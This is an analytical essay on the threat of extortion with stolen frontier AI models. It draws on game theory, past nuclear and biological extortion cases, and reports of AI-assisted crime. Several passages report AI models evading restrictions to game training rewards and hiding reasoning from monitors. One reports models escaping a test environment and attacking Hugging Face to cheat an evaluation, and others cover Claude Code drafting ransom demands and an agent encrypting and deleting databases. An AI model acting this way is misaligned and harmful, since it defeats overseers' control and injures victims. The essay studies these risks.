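Developers restricted access to several models in 2026, so an extortionist would have models to steal that the public can't get. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April. Later that month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed recent warnings about AI, including that one of the latest models was so powerful that its maker wouldn't release it to the public. ORF Middle East reports that only a few hundred approved organizations can use the American models that are best at hacking.

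Developers have also slowed their internal work on models. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an internal research model got past restrictions meant to keep it off outside networks. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of a recent model to strengthen security.

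On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think some internal models are too powerful to release safely. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) summarizes the report, which relied on more than two dozen sources. The sources described models far more powerful than anything available to the public, which were difficult and sometimes impossible to control in tests. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* gives two of their main concerns: that models learn to get around safety rules when this earns them a better score in training, and that they increasingly hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them. Some employees think the companies can fix this, while others want them to stop training new models.

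The sources were anonymous, and unwire.hk notes that neither company has formally decided to stop developing or releasing models. But the companies' replies were fairly close to what the employees said. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

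Statements like these make the harm from a release easier to believe in. They add little to the credibility of the threat, because they don't show whether an extortionist has the model or would publish it. A company that has restricted a model because of its hacking ability can't easily tell the government, or its own directors, that publication would be harmless, and the extortionist can quote the company's statements.

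AI companies' warnings about their own systems help an extortionist more if people believe them. Fortune (2026) reports that skeptics think the companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. If a company had exaggerated, its directors would know and would be less frightened than the public, but government officials who had read only the public statements might still press the company to pay.

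A model can be unfit for release because it helps criminals too much or because it doesn't do what its operators want. The Axios report is mostly about employees' fears of the second problem. A model that its own developer can't control would also be unreliable for criminals who downloaded it, so these fears bear more on the threat to start an agent and let it run than on the threat to release the model.

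### What a loose agent could do

The best-known case of an AI agent getting out of control involved no extortionist. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and the other was more capable. IBTimes UK reports that they escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. ORF Middle East calls it the first reported case of frontier models breaching an outside company during their developer's tests. OpenAI was running many copies at once, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

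Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so someone who started a similar agent and gave up control of it might do serious harm without the skill to plan an attack. But they couldn't be sure whom it would attack, which makes releasing it a poor way to threaten a particular company.

The incident doesn't show that such an agent could keep running once people tried to stop it. OpenAI was running the test and could shut it down. Hugging Face could also defend itself, and used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An extortionist's agent would probably run on rented or stolen computers, and it would stop when their owners noticed and cut it off, unless it had already copied itself to other machines.

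AISI has tested some of the skills this would take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete software tasks of about an hour more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. AISI also tested models on separate steps of self-replication, such as getting access to computing power, and the best models' success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. But the tests used simplified versions of these steps, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing.

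Those results are from 2025, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were newer and more capable, so current models would probably do better. A frontier model's size would still make it harder to spread. Each new copy would need powerful, expensive computers, and their owners would likely notice that someone else was using them.

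## When would a target believe the threat and give in?

Extortion resembles a game with three moves. The extortionist decides whether to make a threat, the target decides whether to give in, and if the target refuses, the extortionist decides whether to carry out the threat. Game theorists solve such a game from the last move to the first, because the best early choices depend on what the other side will do later.

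In the earlier example of Alice and her button, Alice is $500 better off not pressing it once Bob has refused to pay her $1,000. Bob can work this out, so he refuses. Alice can predict his refusal, so she has no reason to make the threat.

The economist Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a formal test called subgame perfection. It rules out any prediction that depends on people doing something they would no longer want to do when the time came. Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of a company that might start a price war if a competitor entered its market. The price war would lose the company money, so the competitor doesn't expect one and enters.

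Daniel Ellsberg lectured on the same difficulty in March 1959. The published version, Ellsberg (1968), *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, uses a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts this or punishes it. Ellsberg argues that threats are usually somewhat implausible because carrying them out would be irrational or leave the threatener worse off.

But Bob doesn't have to be sure that Alice will press the button. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing risks $10,000, so he does better to pay if he thinks the chance that she'll press it is above 10% (assuming payment would stop her). The same calculation applies to the company facing a $20 million demand. If it thinks publication would cost it $200 million, it has a reason to pay once the chance of publication passes 10%. If it counts only $50 million of that as its own loss, the chance has to pass 40%.

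### Gains, losses and retaliation

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, a companion to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, uses ratios to judge when extortion is likely to work. When Alice threatens Bob, one ratio compares her gain if he gives in and her loss if she carries out the threat. Another compares the harm to Bob and the loss to Alice if she carries it out.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* then gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000. If he is certain to use it after she uses hers, the effect is the same as making her button more destructive for both of them. (Bob can go into debt in this example.)

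| | Only Alice has a button | Bob is certain to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's gain if Bob pays | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Alice's loss if she carries out the threat | $500 | $500 + $2,000 = $2,500 |
| Bob's loss if she carries it out | $10,000 | $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Alice's possible gain ÷ possible loss | 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2 | 1,000 ÷ 2,500 = 0.4 |
| Harm to Bob ÷ cost to Alice | 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20 | 11,000 ÷ 2,500 = 4.4 |

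Bob's button cuts Alice's ratio of gain to loss fivefold, to 0.4. By the essay's rule of thumb, extortion should work well only if both ratios are above 1 and Bob loses less by paying than paying would save him. A demand for $1,000 meets the last condition because paying would save Bob $9,000, but a demand for $9,000 would not. Alice's ratio is below 1, though, which should be enough to undermine the threat.

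The ratio of harm to cost is more doubtful as a test of credibility. Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a driver's threat to smash an old car with a new one may work if the other driver believes it, even though the new car is worth more. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, also rejects the idea that a credible threat must hurt the other side more. They are right in the three-move game, because Alice's last decision depends only on her own gains and losses. The ratio is still a reasonable measure of how much pressure she can apply for each dollar she risks.

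Bob's counterthreat has the same weakness as Alice's threat. By the time he would carry it out, he would already have lost his money, and pressing his button would cost him another $1,000. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. A developer also has help from police and prosecutors, who have their own reasons to punish extortionists.

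However, nobody can punish extorters without finding them first. If Alice thinks Bob has only a one-in-ten chance of finding her, his button adds $200 to her expected loss instead of $2,000. The law may also be a weaker deterrent by the time thieves decide whether to publish a stolen model. They already face prison for stealing it and demanding money, so only the extra punishment for publishing gives them a reason not to.

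### Reputation and anger

Extortionists who wouldn't want to carry out a threat if the target refused may still want to commit to it, because they won't have to carry it out if it works. Schelling treats this as a problem of commitment. Ellsberg listed four solutions: binding oneself irrevocably, staking something one would lose by backing down, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational.

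A reputation for carrying out threats is one thing an extortionist can lose by backing down. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has many other accidents to settle. Suppose Alice has ten more targets to threaten after Bob. If destroying his money makes each of them 10 percentage points more likely to pay $1,000, her expected gain is $1,000 (10 × 10% × $1,000), twice what destroying it costs her.

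*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) considers a chain that faces a possible competitor in each of 20 towns and threatens to fight any that enter. In the last town, it has no later competitors to deter, so it won't fight. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town can't make the last threat credible, and the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten thought people wouldn't really behave this way, and that explaining what they do would take a theory of limited rationality.

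A gang that steals company data every month has more to gain from a reputation than thieves who have one frontier model and may never get another. A reputation also requires a name that later targets recognize. Thieves who invent a new name to hide from the police have no record to show targets, and can drop the name if they back down.

Anger can make a threat credible even if there are no later targets. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) tested this in *Credible Threats* with a game in which the first player can share, taking $7 and leaving the second player $13, or grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept $3 while she takes $17, or punish her so that both get nothing. Punishing costs him $3, so he should accept if he cares only about money.

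In their theory, his frustration is the gap between what he expected and the best he can still get. If he expected $13, the gap is $10. Accepting is then worth 3 − *θ* × 10 × 17 to him, where *θ* is his tendency to take out frustration on the other player. Punishing is worth zero, so he punishes if *θ* is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, he isn't frustrated and accepts the $3. A threat can change whether he punishes or accepts, because he expects her to share if he thinks she believes it. In the experiment, threats led to more costly punishment and deterred other players from grabbing.

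Volunteers playing for a few dollars are in a very different position from criminals demanding millions. But the theory suggests that thieves who were confident of being paid might publish a model out of spite if the target refused. It takes less anger to punish someone when doing so is easy, and uploading a file takes very little effort.

### Selten's kidnapper

*A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) analyses how much a kidnapper could gain from a small chance of losing control. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) sets out Selten's game in full. The kidnapper demands a ransom *D* and the family offers *C*. If *C* is less than *D*, he may irrationally kill the hostage, with probability *a* × (1 − *C*/*D*). That probability is zero if the family offers the full ransom and *a* if it offers nothing. If he stays calm, he always releases the hostage, because killing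 gains him nothing. The police then catch him with probability *q*. If they catch him after he has released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

The most he can demand and still expect the family to pay in full is

*D* = *a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*),

where *W* is the family's loss if the hostage dies, expressed in money. Suppose *a* is 0.25, *W* is $10 million and *q* is 0.2. The kidnapper can then demand $2.5 million (0.2 × $10 million ÷ 0.8). The family pays, so he never kills anyone.

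If the police raise their chance of catching the kidnapper to 0.5, his demand rises to $4 million, because the family is more likely to recover the ransom and therefore more willing to pay it. But if being caught costs him the equivalent of $5 million, he goes from an expected gain of $1 million to an expected loss of $500,000, and does better not to kidnap anyone.

Iqbal and colleagues also let the kidnappers' chance of capture depend on whether the hostage survives. Extra police effort against kidnappers who kill doesn't help families recover a ransom, so it doesn't make them more willing to pay. The equivalent for a stolen model would be to pursue thieves much harder if they publish it.

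Thieves who steal a model can't return it the way a kidnapper returns a hostage, because they can keep a copy. The developer may also have only a vague idea of *W*, whereas a hostage's family knows what it stands to lose.

### Automatic release

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine, a computer connected to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the earth. If anyone attacked the United States, it would set off the bombs without any human decision, and nobody could stop it. He wasn't proposing to build one. According to the introduction to *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an extract from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, he wanted to dramatize how absurd it was to assume that any nuclear war would be instant, automatic and total.

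The Hudson Institute, which Herman Kahn helped found, lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine does badly on the last. In a passage quoted on Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, he objects that if deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people too automatically. He adds that even a version leaders could control would give a few individuals too much power over the world.

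For an automatic threat to work, the target also has to know about it. In an extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, Ellsberg recalls that the film *Dr. Strangelove* borrowed Kahn's machine. In the film, the Soviet leader has installed one without telling anybody, and a rogue American commander sets it off.

Extortionists could arrange for a model's weights to be published at a deadline unless they cancel the release. This is a much weaker commitment than Kahn's machine, because if they can cancel after the target pays, they can also cancel after it refuses. The target can't inspect the arrangement to see whether they have made that impossible. The arrangement is more useful as protection against the police, because arresting the group wouldn't stop the release and might prevent anyone from cancelling it.

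Extortionists can also make their threat more credible by letting somebody else decide whether to carry it out. Slantchev gives the example of a civilian government that lets the military control its nuclear weapons, because the military may be quicker to use them. Thieves could similarly give a copy of the model to an accomplice who believes it should be public, but the accomplice might publish it even if the target paid.

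### Small steps and shared risks

A large threat becomes easier to believe if the extortionist can carry it out a little at a time. In Schelling's example, a recipient of foreign aid may not believe a donor that threatens to end all aid. But the donor can withhold a small amount for each misuse of funds, and the first few cuts show that it is serious. Lapsus$ did something like this when it leaked part of Nvidia's data and threatened to publish more.

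A model's weights are harder to release in pieces. An incomplete copy may not run, so nearly all the damage might come from releasing the last piece. Thieves with several models could publish the least dangerous one first.

Schelling also distinguishes between threats meant to stop people from acting and threats meant to make them act. The second kind often requires the threatener to start the punishment and continue until the target complies. Slantchev adds that such a threat needs a deadline, since the target could otherwise stall indefinitely. A ransom demand is a threat of this kind, which helps explain why TeamPCP gave Mistral a week and Lapsus$ gave Nvidia until March 4.

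When a threatened harm can't be carried out in parts, an extortionist can instead create a small chance of the whole harm. Schelling defines brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk that one doesn't completely control. He imagines two people in a boat. If one says "row, or I'll drown us both", the other won't believe him, but may start rowing if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over. Schelling's version for nuclear war is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a small chance of starting a war each time, until the enemy complies. At a risk of 1% a week, the chance of disaster within ten weeks is almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

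A threat to release a dangerous AI agent can be hard to believe because the agent might also harm the person making the threat. The threat might be more convincing if the extortionist were already running the agent with poor safeguards and it could escape at any time. But the target gains little by paying unless the extortionist can then end the risk by shutting the agent down, and being able to shut it down at any time makes the risk look less real.

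### Applying this to a stolen model

Uploading a file costs almost nothing, but thieves who publish a model give up whatever else they could have done with it. Suppose the thieves in the hypothetical case have a foreign buyer who will pay $15 million if the model stays secret. Publishing it would lose them that sale, so their ratio of possible gain to loss is about 1.3 ($20 million ÷ $15 million). If they have no buyer and publishing costs them $100,000 in extra legal risk, the ratio is 200. A threat to publish is therefore more credible from thieves who have no other use for the model, though those with a buyer can more credibly threaten to sell it.

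Thieves without a buyer can still wait and ask for less. A company that refuses to pay $20 million might still pay $5 million after a month, and the thieves lose that chance if they publish the model. The chance is worth less as open-weight models catch up with the stolen one.

An extortionist has more to lose by starting an uncontrolled agent, since it could harm them too. If Alice's button also destroyed all of her own money, the ratio of harm to cost would fall from 20 to 1, and *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* treats that threat as not credible. An extortionist who expects to be safe from the agent has less to lose, but would have to convince the target of this.

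The target also has to believe that the extortionist has the model. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the thieves have a complete copy and, if they have one, a 30% chance that they would publish it. If publication would cost the company $200 million, its expected loss from refusing is $12 million (0.2 × 0.3 × $200 million), which is less than the ransom. If the thieves send a sample of the files that raises the 20% to 80%, the expected loss becomes $48 million. Proof of possession can therefore persuade the company to pay, even if the company learns nothing about whether the thieves would publish.

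Giving proof can also help investigators identify the thieves. A developer can compare the sample with its own files and may be able to tell which version was copied, roughly when, and who had access to it, which is especially dangerous for an insider. The sample proves only that the thieves have that part of the model, and sending more gives investigators more evidence.

Bluffing avoids these risks, and it can work. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), an article by the economist Tim Harford, describes an old woman who took a glass of clear liquid into a bank in December 1958. She handed the teller a note threatening to throw the liquid, which she claimed was acid, unless she got the money. Throwing it would have gained her nothing and lengthened her prison sentence, but the teller gave her a bagful of cash. When the police caught her during a later robbery, the glass contained tap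 water.

Harford points out that the money wasn't the teller's own, so the teller had little to lose by complying. A company's directors are in a similar position if they can pay with the shareholders' or an insurer's money, though they may have to explain the payment later. Harford also thinks a small doubt about whether the other person is rational can make a threat much more effective, and robbing a bank with a glass of liquid gives the teller reason for that doubt.

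A target may also be unable to judge how dangerous the model is. The developer can run tests on its own copy, though the results may not show what thousands of strangers would do with it. A government or hospital that receives the same threat may have no access to the model. It would have to rely on the developer, which might exaggerate the danger to get help or play it down to protect its reputation.

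Thieves could send demands to several of these targets at once, but each target may then be less willing to pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that each would hope the others pay, and would worry that it could pay and still suffer the harm because another target refused.

### What if the extortionist isn't rational?

But some extortionists don't weigh costs and benefits like this. An insider who has just lost his job may want revenge more than money, and members of a cult may not care whether they survive. A target who reasons backward would ignore the people most likely to carry out their threats.

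But a target that uses this reasoning doesn't have to assume that everyone is rational. Selten's kidnapper would never calmly choose to kill, but the family pays because he might do it anyway. The company can likewise estimate the chance that an unstable extortionist would publish and compare the expected harm with the demand.

Ideological extortionists can pursue unusual goals rationally. Suppose activists threaten to publish a model unless its developer stops training new ones. If they also think the model should be public, they lose nothing by publishing it and get something they want. The three-move game then predicts that they will publish it if the developer refuses. But the developer gains nothing by giving in if they would publish it anyway.

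It's much harder to tell which kind of extortionist has sent the demand. Calm extortionists benefit from seeming angry or fanatical, so a furious message is weak evidence that the sender really is. Some extortionists bluff, and others make threats sincerely and then change their minds, as Schelling observes of nations in *The Art of Commitment*. Evidence that is hard to fake is more useful, such as a record of publishing other stolen files after a target refused. A group whose first demand involves a stolen frontier model won't have that record, so the company would have to guess.

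## Have threats with nuclear or biological weapons worked?

Governments and criminals have threatened to use weapons of mass destruction for decades. Nuclear-armed states have seldom won concessions by threatening to use their weapons. As far as anyone knows, every criminal who has claimed to have a nuclear bomb was lying.

### Threats by nuclear-armed states

*Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) examines 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Some states put the threat into words and others just moved troops. The study excludes threats meant only to stop another state from acting, and demands between states already at war. Because states sometimes made demands jointly, the 210 occasions yield 242 pairs of threatener and target. The threatener had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs.

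Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met all the demands and the threatener didn't have to use military force. By that standard, nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. When only the threatener had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%. After they allowed for factors such as conventional military strength and the stakes, the predicted success rate was 29% for nuclear-armed states and 41% for others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore didn't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they found no sign that the weapons help.

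A threat counts as successful only if the target meets the demands in full, so an extortionist who demanded $20 million from a company and settled for $5 million would count as having failed. But nuclear-armed states still had no advantage under a looser standard, which required only that the target meet any of the demands and suffer fewer than 100 deaths.

Sechser and Fuhrmann think most nuclear threats made to extract a concession aren't credible. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory or rescuing hostages, so a state can only use them to punish a refusal. It could then expect sanctions and isolation, which the concession is rarely worth. In 1979, American threats didn't get Iran to release the hostages taken at the US embassy, although Iran would have lost little by releasing them.

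Brinkmanship is supposed to get around this problem, but leaders seem reluctant to try it. Nuclear-armed states staged a show of force in 78% of cases, hardly more than the 74% for other states.

### Why other studies disagree

*Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail against states without nuclear weapons. Kroenig (2013) reports that states with a nuclear advantage over their opponents tend to win even when both sides have nuclear weapons.

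Both studies use a data set of crises, many of which involve no threat of the kind Sechser and Fuhrmann examined. They cite an analysis that found no coercive threat in about 85% of the entries. The data set also counts victories won by fighting as successes. It lists the 1991 Gulf War as a success for the United States, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count the American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait as a failure, because Iraq refused and the United States had to go to war. Their approach is better for judging extortion, since an extortionist who has to carry out the threat hasn't got what they demanded.

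Kroenig objects that almost nothing predicts success in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, not even conventional military strength, and that the few clear results seem to favor weak states. He thinks this is so implausible that other researchers shouldn't use the data. The results are odd, but they could have an explanation other than bad data. A reader of his post suggested that weak states avoid crises unless the odds are in their favor. Kroenig replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann's own checks had ruled this out.

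Downes and Glaser (2024) point out in *Compelling with the Bomb* that in most of the cases either side studied, nobody threatened to use nuclear weapons. By their count, only six of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data were nuclear threats. These studies therefore mainly test whether having nuclear weapons helps a state's threats succeed, but a company facing extortion would want to know what happens when someone threatens to use such a weapon.

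Downes and Glaser found ten such threats since 1945, in nine disputes, and judge that three succeeded.

| Year | Threat | Demand | Did the target expect a nuclear threat? | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | US to Japan | Surrender | No | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union to Britain and France | Withdraw from Suez | No | No; they withdrew, very likely for other reasons |
| 1958 | Soviet Union to Britain, France and US | Leave West Berlin | Yes | No |
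| 1961 | Soviet Union to Britain, France and US | Leave West Berlin | Yes | No |
| 1962 | US to Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Partly | Yes |
| 1969 | Soviet Union to China (two threats) | Return to border talks | Yes | First no, second yes |
| 1969 | US to Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Yes | No |
| 1973 | US to Egypt | Withdraw a request for foreign troops | No | No; Egypt complied, very likely for other reasons |
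| 2001–2002 | India to Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists | Yes | No |

The successful threats aren't very encouraging for an extortionist. The United States had already destroyed Hiroshima when it threatened Japan with more atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days later. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States made concessions in return, including a secret promise to remove its own missiles from Turkey. In 1969 the Soviet Union demanded only that China resume negotiations.

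Downes and Glaser argue that a threat's success depends partly on whether the target expected it. When a dispute escalates slowly, governments that don't care much about the issue tend to give way early, so those that remain are hard to frighten. A surprise threat also reaches governments that would have given way, so the threatener's power to do harm should have more effect on the outcome. A company that first learns of a theft from a ransom note is similarly surprised, which might make it more likely to give in than most of the governments in the table. But of the three threats that came as a complete surprise, only the one to Japan succeeded.

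### Letters about nuclear bombs

In October 1970, someone sent a written threat to blow up Orlando, Florida, unless he got $1 million, and included a drawing of a hydrogen bomb. The sender turned out to be a 14-year-old boy. Gizmodo also mentions a March 1973 threat to destroy Chicago.

In May 1974 the FBI received a letter demanding $200,000 and threatening to explode a nuclear bomb in Boston. The government sent scientists to look for it, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), they and their equipment arrived at different airports. WGCU (2024), a public radio station in Florida, reports that the searchers never entered the city. The FBI left a bag of fake money at the ransom drop-off point, but nobody came for it, and officials concluded that the threat was a hoax.

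The government responded to this failure by creating the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), a group of scientists who could find and disarm a bomb. Most accounts date this to 1974, but Reed dates it to November 1975, when the team absorbed an earlier project that had a search van with radiation detectors. By one often-repeated count, NEST heard of about 125 threats over the following decades and responded to 30, and all were false alarms.

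These letters show that the size of a threatened harm is a poor guide to whether to pay, because anyone can send such a letter and a hoaxer can always threaten a bigger bomb. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials in 1974 had put the chance that the Boston bomb was real at one in 10,000 and the damage it would do at $100 billion. The expected damage would have been $10 million, 50 times the ransom, so paying might have looked worthwhile. The officials needed a better way to tell whether there was a bomb.

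They had little to go on besides the letters. *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages* (1985), which examines whether a writer's style can help show if a threat is credible, calls that judgment one of the hardest problems. A developer threatened with the release of a stolen model can judge more easily, because it can ask for a sample of the files. It should still expect hoaxes, especially after news reports about a dangerous model or a break-in.

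### Real uranium in Wilmington

One extortionist had nuclear material, though not a bomb. On Monday, January 29, 1979, the manager of General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, found a letter and a sample of uranium powder at his office door. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attempted Extortion* (1979), the letter's writer said he had taken two containers from the plant, gave their serial numbers and weight, and demanded $100,000 in cash by Thursday.

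He threatened to send samples to newspaper editors, senators and leaders of anti-nuclear groups if the company didn't pay. If it still refused, he would scatter the powder from one container in a large American city. He would do the same with the other container in another city unless he got a further $100,000.

The manager confirmed that the serial numbers were genuine and the containers were missing. According to General Electric's own account, *Safeguards System Response in an Actual Uranium Diversion Incident* (Hendry, 1980), the company had noticed the loss and started an investigation before managers received the letter. On Thursday the FBI arrested a temporary employee of one of the plant's subcontractors. It recovered all the uranium.

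The containers held about 66 kilograms of material, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I. thwarts uranium plot* gives 68. The uranium was enriched to 2.6%, compared with about 90% in a typical uranium weapon, so nobody could have made a bomb from it without enriching it much further. It was also only weakly radioactive. Scattering it would probably have caused a lot of fear and an expensive cleanup, but few if any deaths.

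This is the closest nuclear precedent for an insider who steals a model. The extortionist proved he had the material, set a deadline and planned to begin with a small step that would make his larger threats easier to believe. But the proof also showed that he had been inside the plant, which narrowed the list of suspects. The FBI arrested someone three days after the manager found the letter.

### Biological threats and Aum Shinrikyo

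Biological extortion has far fewer recorded cases. In 1984, somebody sent letters threatening to spread foot-and-mouth disease among animals in Queensland, Australia, unless the state reformed its prisons. The police traced the letters to a prisoner, who isn't known to have had any of the virus.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had real weapons and made no demands. In the early 1990s it tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. It then made the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon. In June 1994 it killed seven people with sarin in Matsumoto, and an eighth victim died years later. In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

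Aum had practical goals as well as apocalyptic beliefs. Its attack in Matsumoto targeted judges hearing a case against the cult, and its attack in Tokyo was apparently meant to disrupt a police raid. But Aum pursued these goals by attacking rather than making threats, so it had good reason to keep its weapons secret, whereas an extortionist has to tell the target about the weapon.

Paying a ransom won't stop a group that wants to cause the harm, because such a group isn't trying to extort anyone. The long record of nuclear hoaxes is therefore no evidence that such groups are harmless. If one of them stole a dangerous AI model, it would probably use the model without contacting the developer, so the lack of a demand after a known theft is not a good sign.

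### How far do these cases carry over to AI?

The biggest difference is that model weights can be copied. General Electric could count its containers when they came back and know that the danger was over. If police recover a stolen model, they can't know whether the thief gave someone else a copy. Germs are a closer comparison than uranium because someone can grow more from a small sample, but growing them takes skill and suitable equipment that copying a file doesn't require.

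A theft of weights is also harder to detect than a theft of uranium, because a thief can copy the weights without removing anything from the developer's servers. Records of network traffic or of who opened the files may be the only evidence. Searchers can drive around a city with radiation detectors to look for uranium, but they have no similar way to find a file on somebody's hard drive. The developer might not know about the theft until it receives the demand, though the demand at least gives it time to prepare.

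Extortionists are hard to identify in both cases, but those using AI have some advantages. A state that makes a nuclear threat usually wants the target to know who it is, which exposes it to retaliation. The Boston extortionist could hide his name but had to send somebody to collect the cash, and the FBI could watch the bag. A gang that takes payment in cryptocurrency doesn't have to collect it in person.

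Identifying the stolen material doesn't necessarily identify the thief either. After anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI traced the bacteria to a single flask at an Army laboratory. More than 100 people had access to the flask or samples from it, and the FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it held responsible. A developer may have just as much trouble working out who copied its model.

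The evidence from states is less reassuring when the extorter is anonymous. Nuclear threats often fail because the threatener would face severe consequences for carrying them out, but a gang that expects to stay hidden would face much milder ones for publishing a file. States also find it hard to hide a major concession, whereas a company might pay a ransom secretly. Sechser and Fuhrmann's 20% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI extortion would succeed, and could easily be too low.

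Far more people could get hold of a model than a nuclear bomb. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so officials have good reason to doubt a stranger who claims to have one. A stranger who claims to have a frontier model is probably lying too, but is more believable because an employee or a skilled intruder might have copied it. If the thief has shared the model, several people could each demand money from the developer. Paying one of them wouldn't stop the others, but once any of them published the model, the rest could no longer threaten to release it.

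## Can AI systems carry out extortion themselves?

Someone who steals a capable model could also use it to run the extortion, by having it study the target, suggest a price and write the demand. Criminals have used AI systems this way since at least 2025. An AI system might also extort people for its own ends. Models have done that in simulated companies, but no real case seems to have become public.

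### A criminal with an AI assistant

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal relied entirely on the threat of publication and didn't lock victims' files. In ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, and gave victims two or three days to pay.

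The criminal supplied the goal, a file of preferred methods and a false story about testing networks with their owners' permission. Claude Code did much of the remaining work. It looked for poorly protected networks, helped the criminal get into them and chose which files to copy. It then read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The ransom notes it wrote mentioned each victim's finances, its number of employees and the regulators who might take an interest in the stolen files.

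Claude Code also produced "profit plans" that compared ways to make money from the same theft, such as demanding payment from the organization, selling the data to other criminals, or blackmailing individuals named in it. In a simulated example that Anthropic published, the plan is to sell the data if the organization refuses to pay. That makes the threat more credible, because the criminal can profit by carrying it out.

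TeamPCP didn't tailor its price to Mistral this way. A gang that had stolen a developer's emails along with its model could ask an AI system to search the emails for signs of how much the directors feared publication. People could do this too, but would take much longer.

Anthropic banned the accounts and started building a tool to detect similar activity. It could do this because the criminal was using a model on Anthropic's servers. A gang running a stolen or open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't face account bans or monitoring by the developer.

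### An attack run by an AI agent

In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described an attack that it thinks an AI agent ran from start to finish. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls it the first documented case of its kind and names the operator JADEPUFFER. The agent got into a server running software for building AI applications and collected passwords and keys there. It then attacked a separate company's database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Afterwards it deleted entire databases.

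Clark bases this conclusion partly on comments in the agent's commands, where it explained the purpose of each step and said which databases it expected to bring the best return. People rarely write such comments in commands they will use only once, but AI models do it routinely. The agent also corrected mistakes quickly. When it couldn't log in to an account it had created, it worked out why and replaced the account within 31 seconds. And it acted on ordinary written text it found during the attack in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

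The Bitcoin address in the ransom note may not belong to the operator. It appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the agent may have reproduced it from its training data. But it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years, and Clark can't rule out that the operator controls it. If the agent reproduced the address by mistake, a victim who paid would have sent the money to a stranger.

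The comments and quick corrections are good evidence that an AI system wrote the commands, but they don't show that it worked without human help. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks a person who didn't seem very skilled was still directing the model (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). Silicon Canals, a technology news site, argues that people still do the difficult parts if they have to choose the victim, set up the computers and obtain the database password. Clark doesn't know where the agent got that password.

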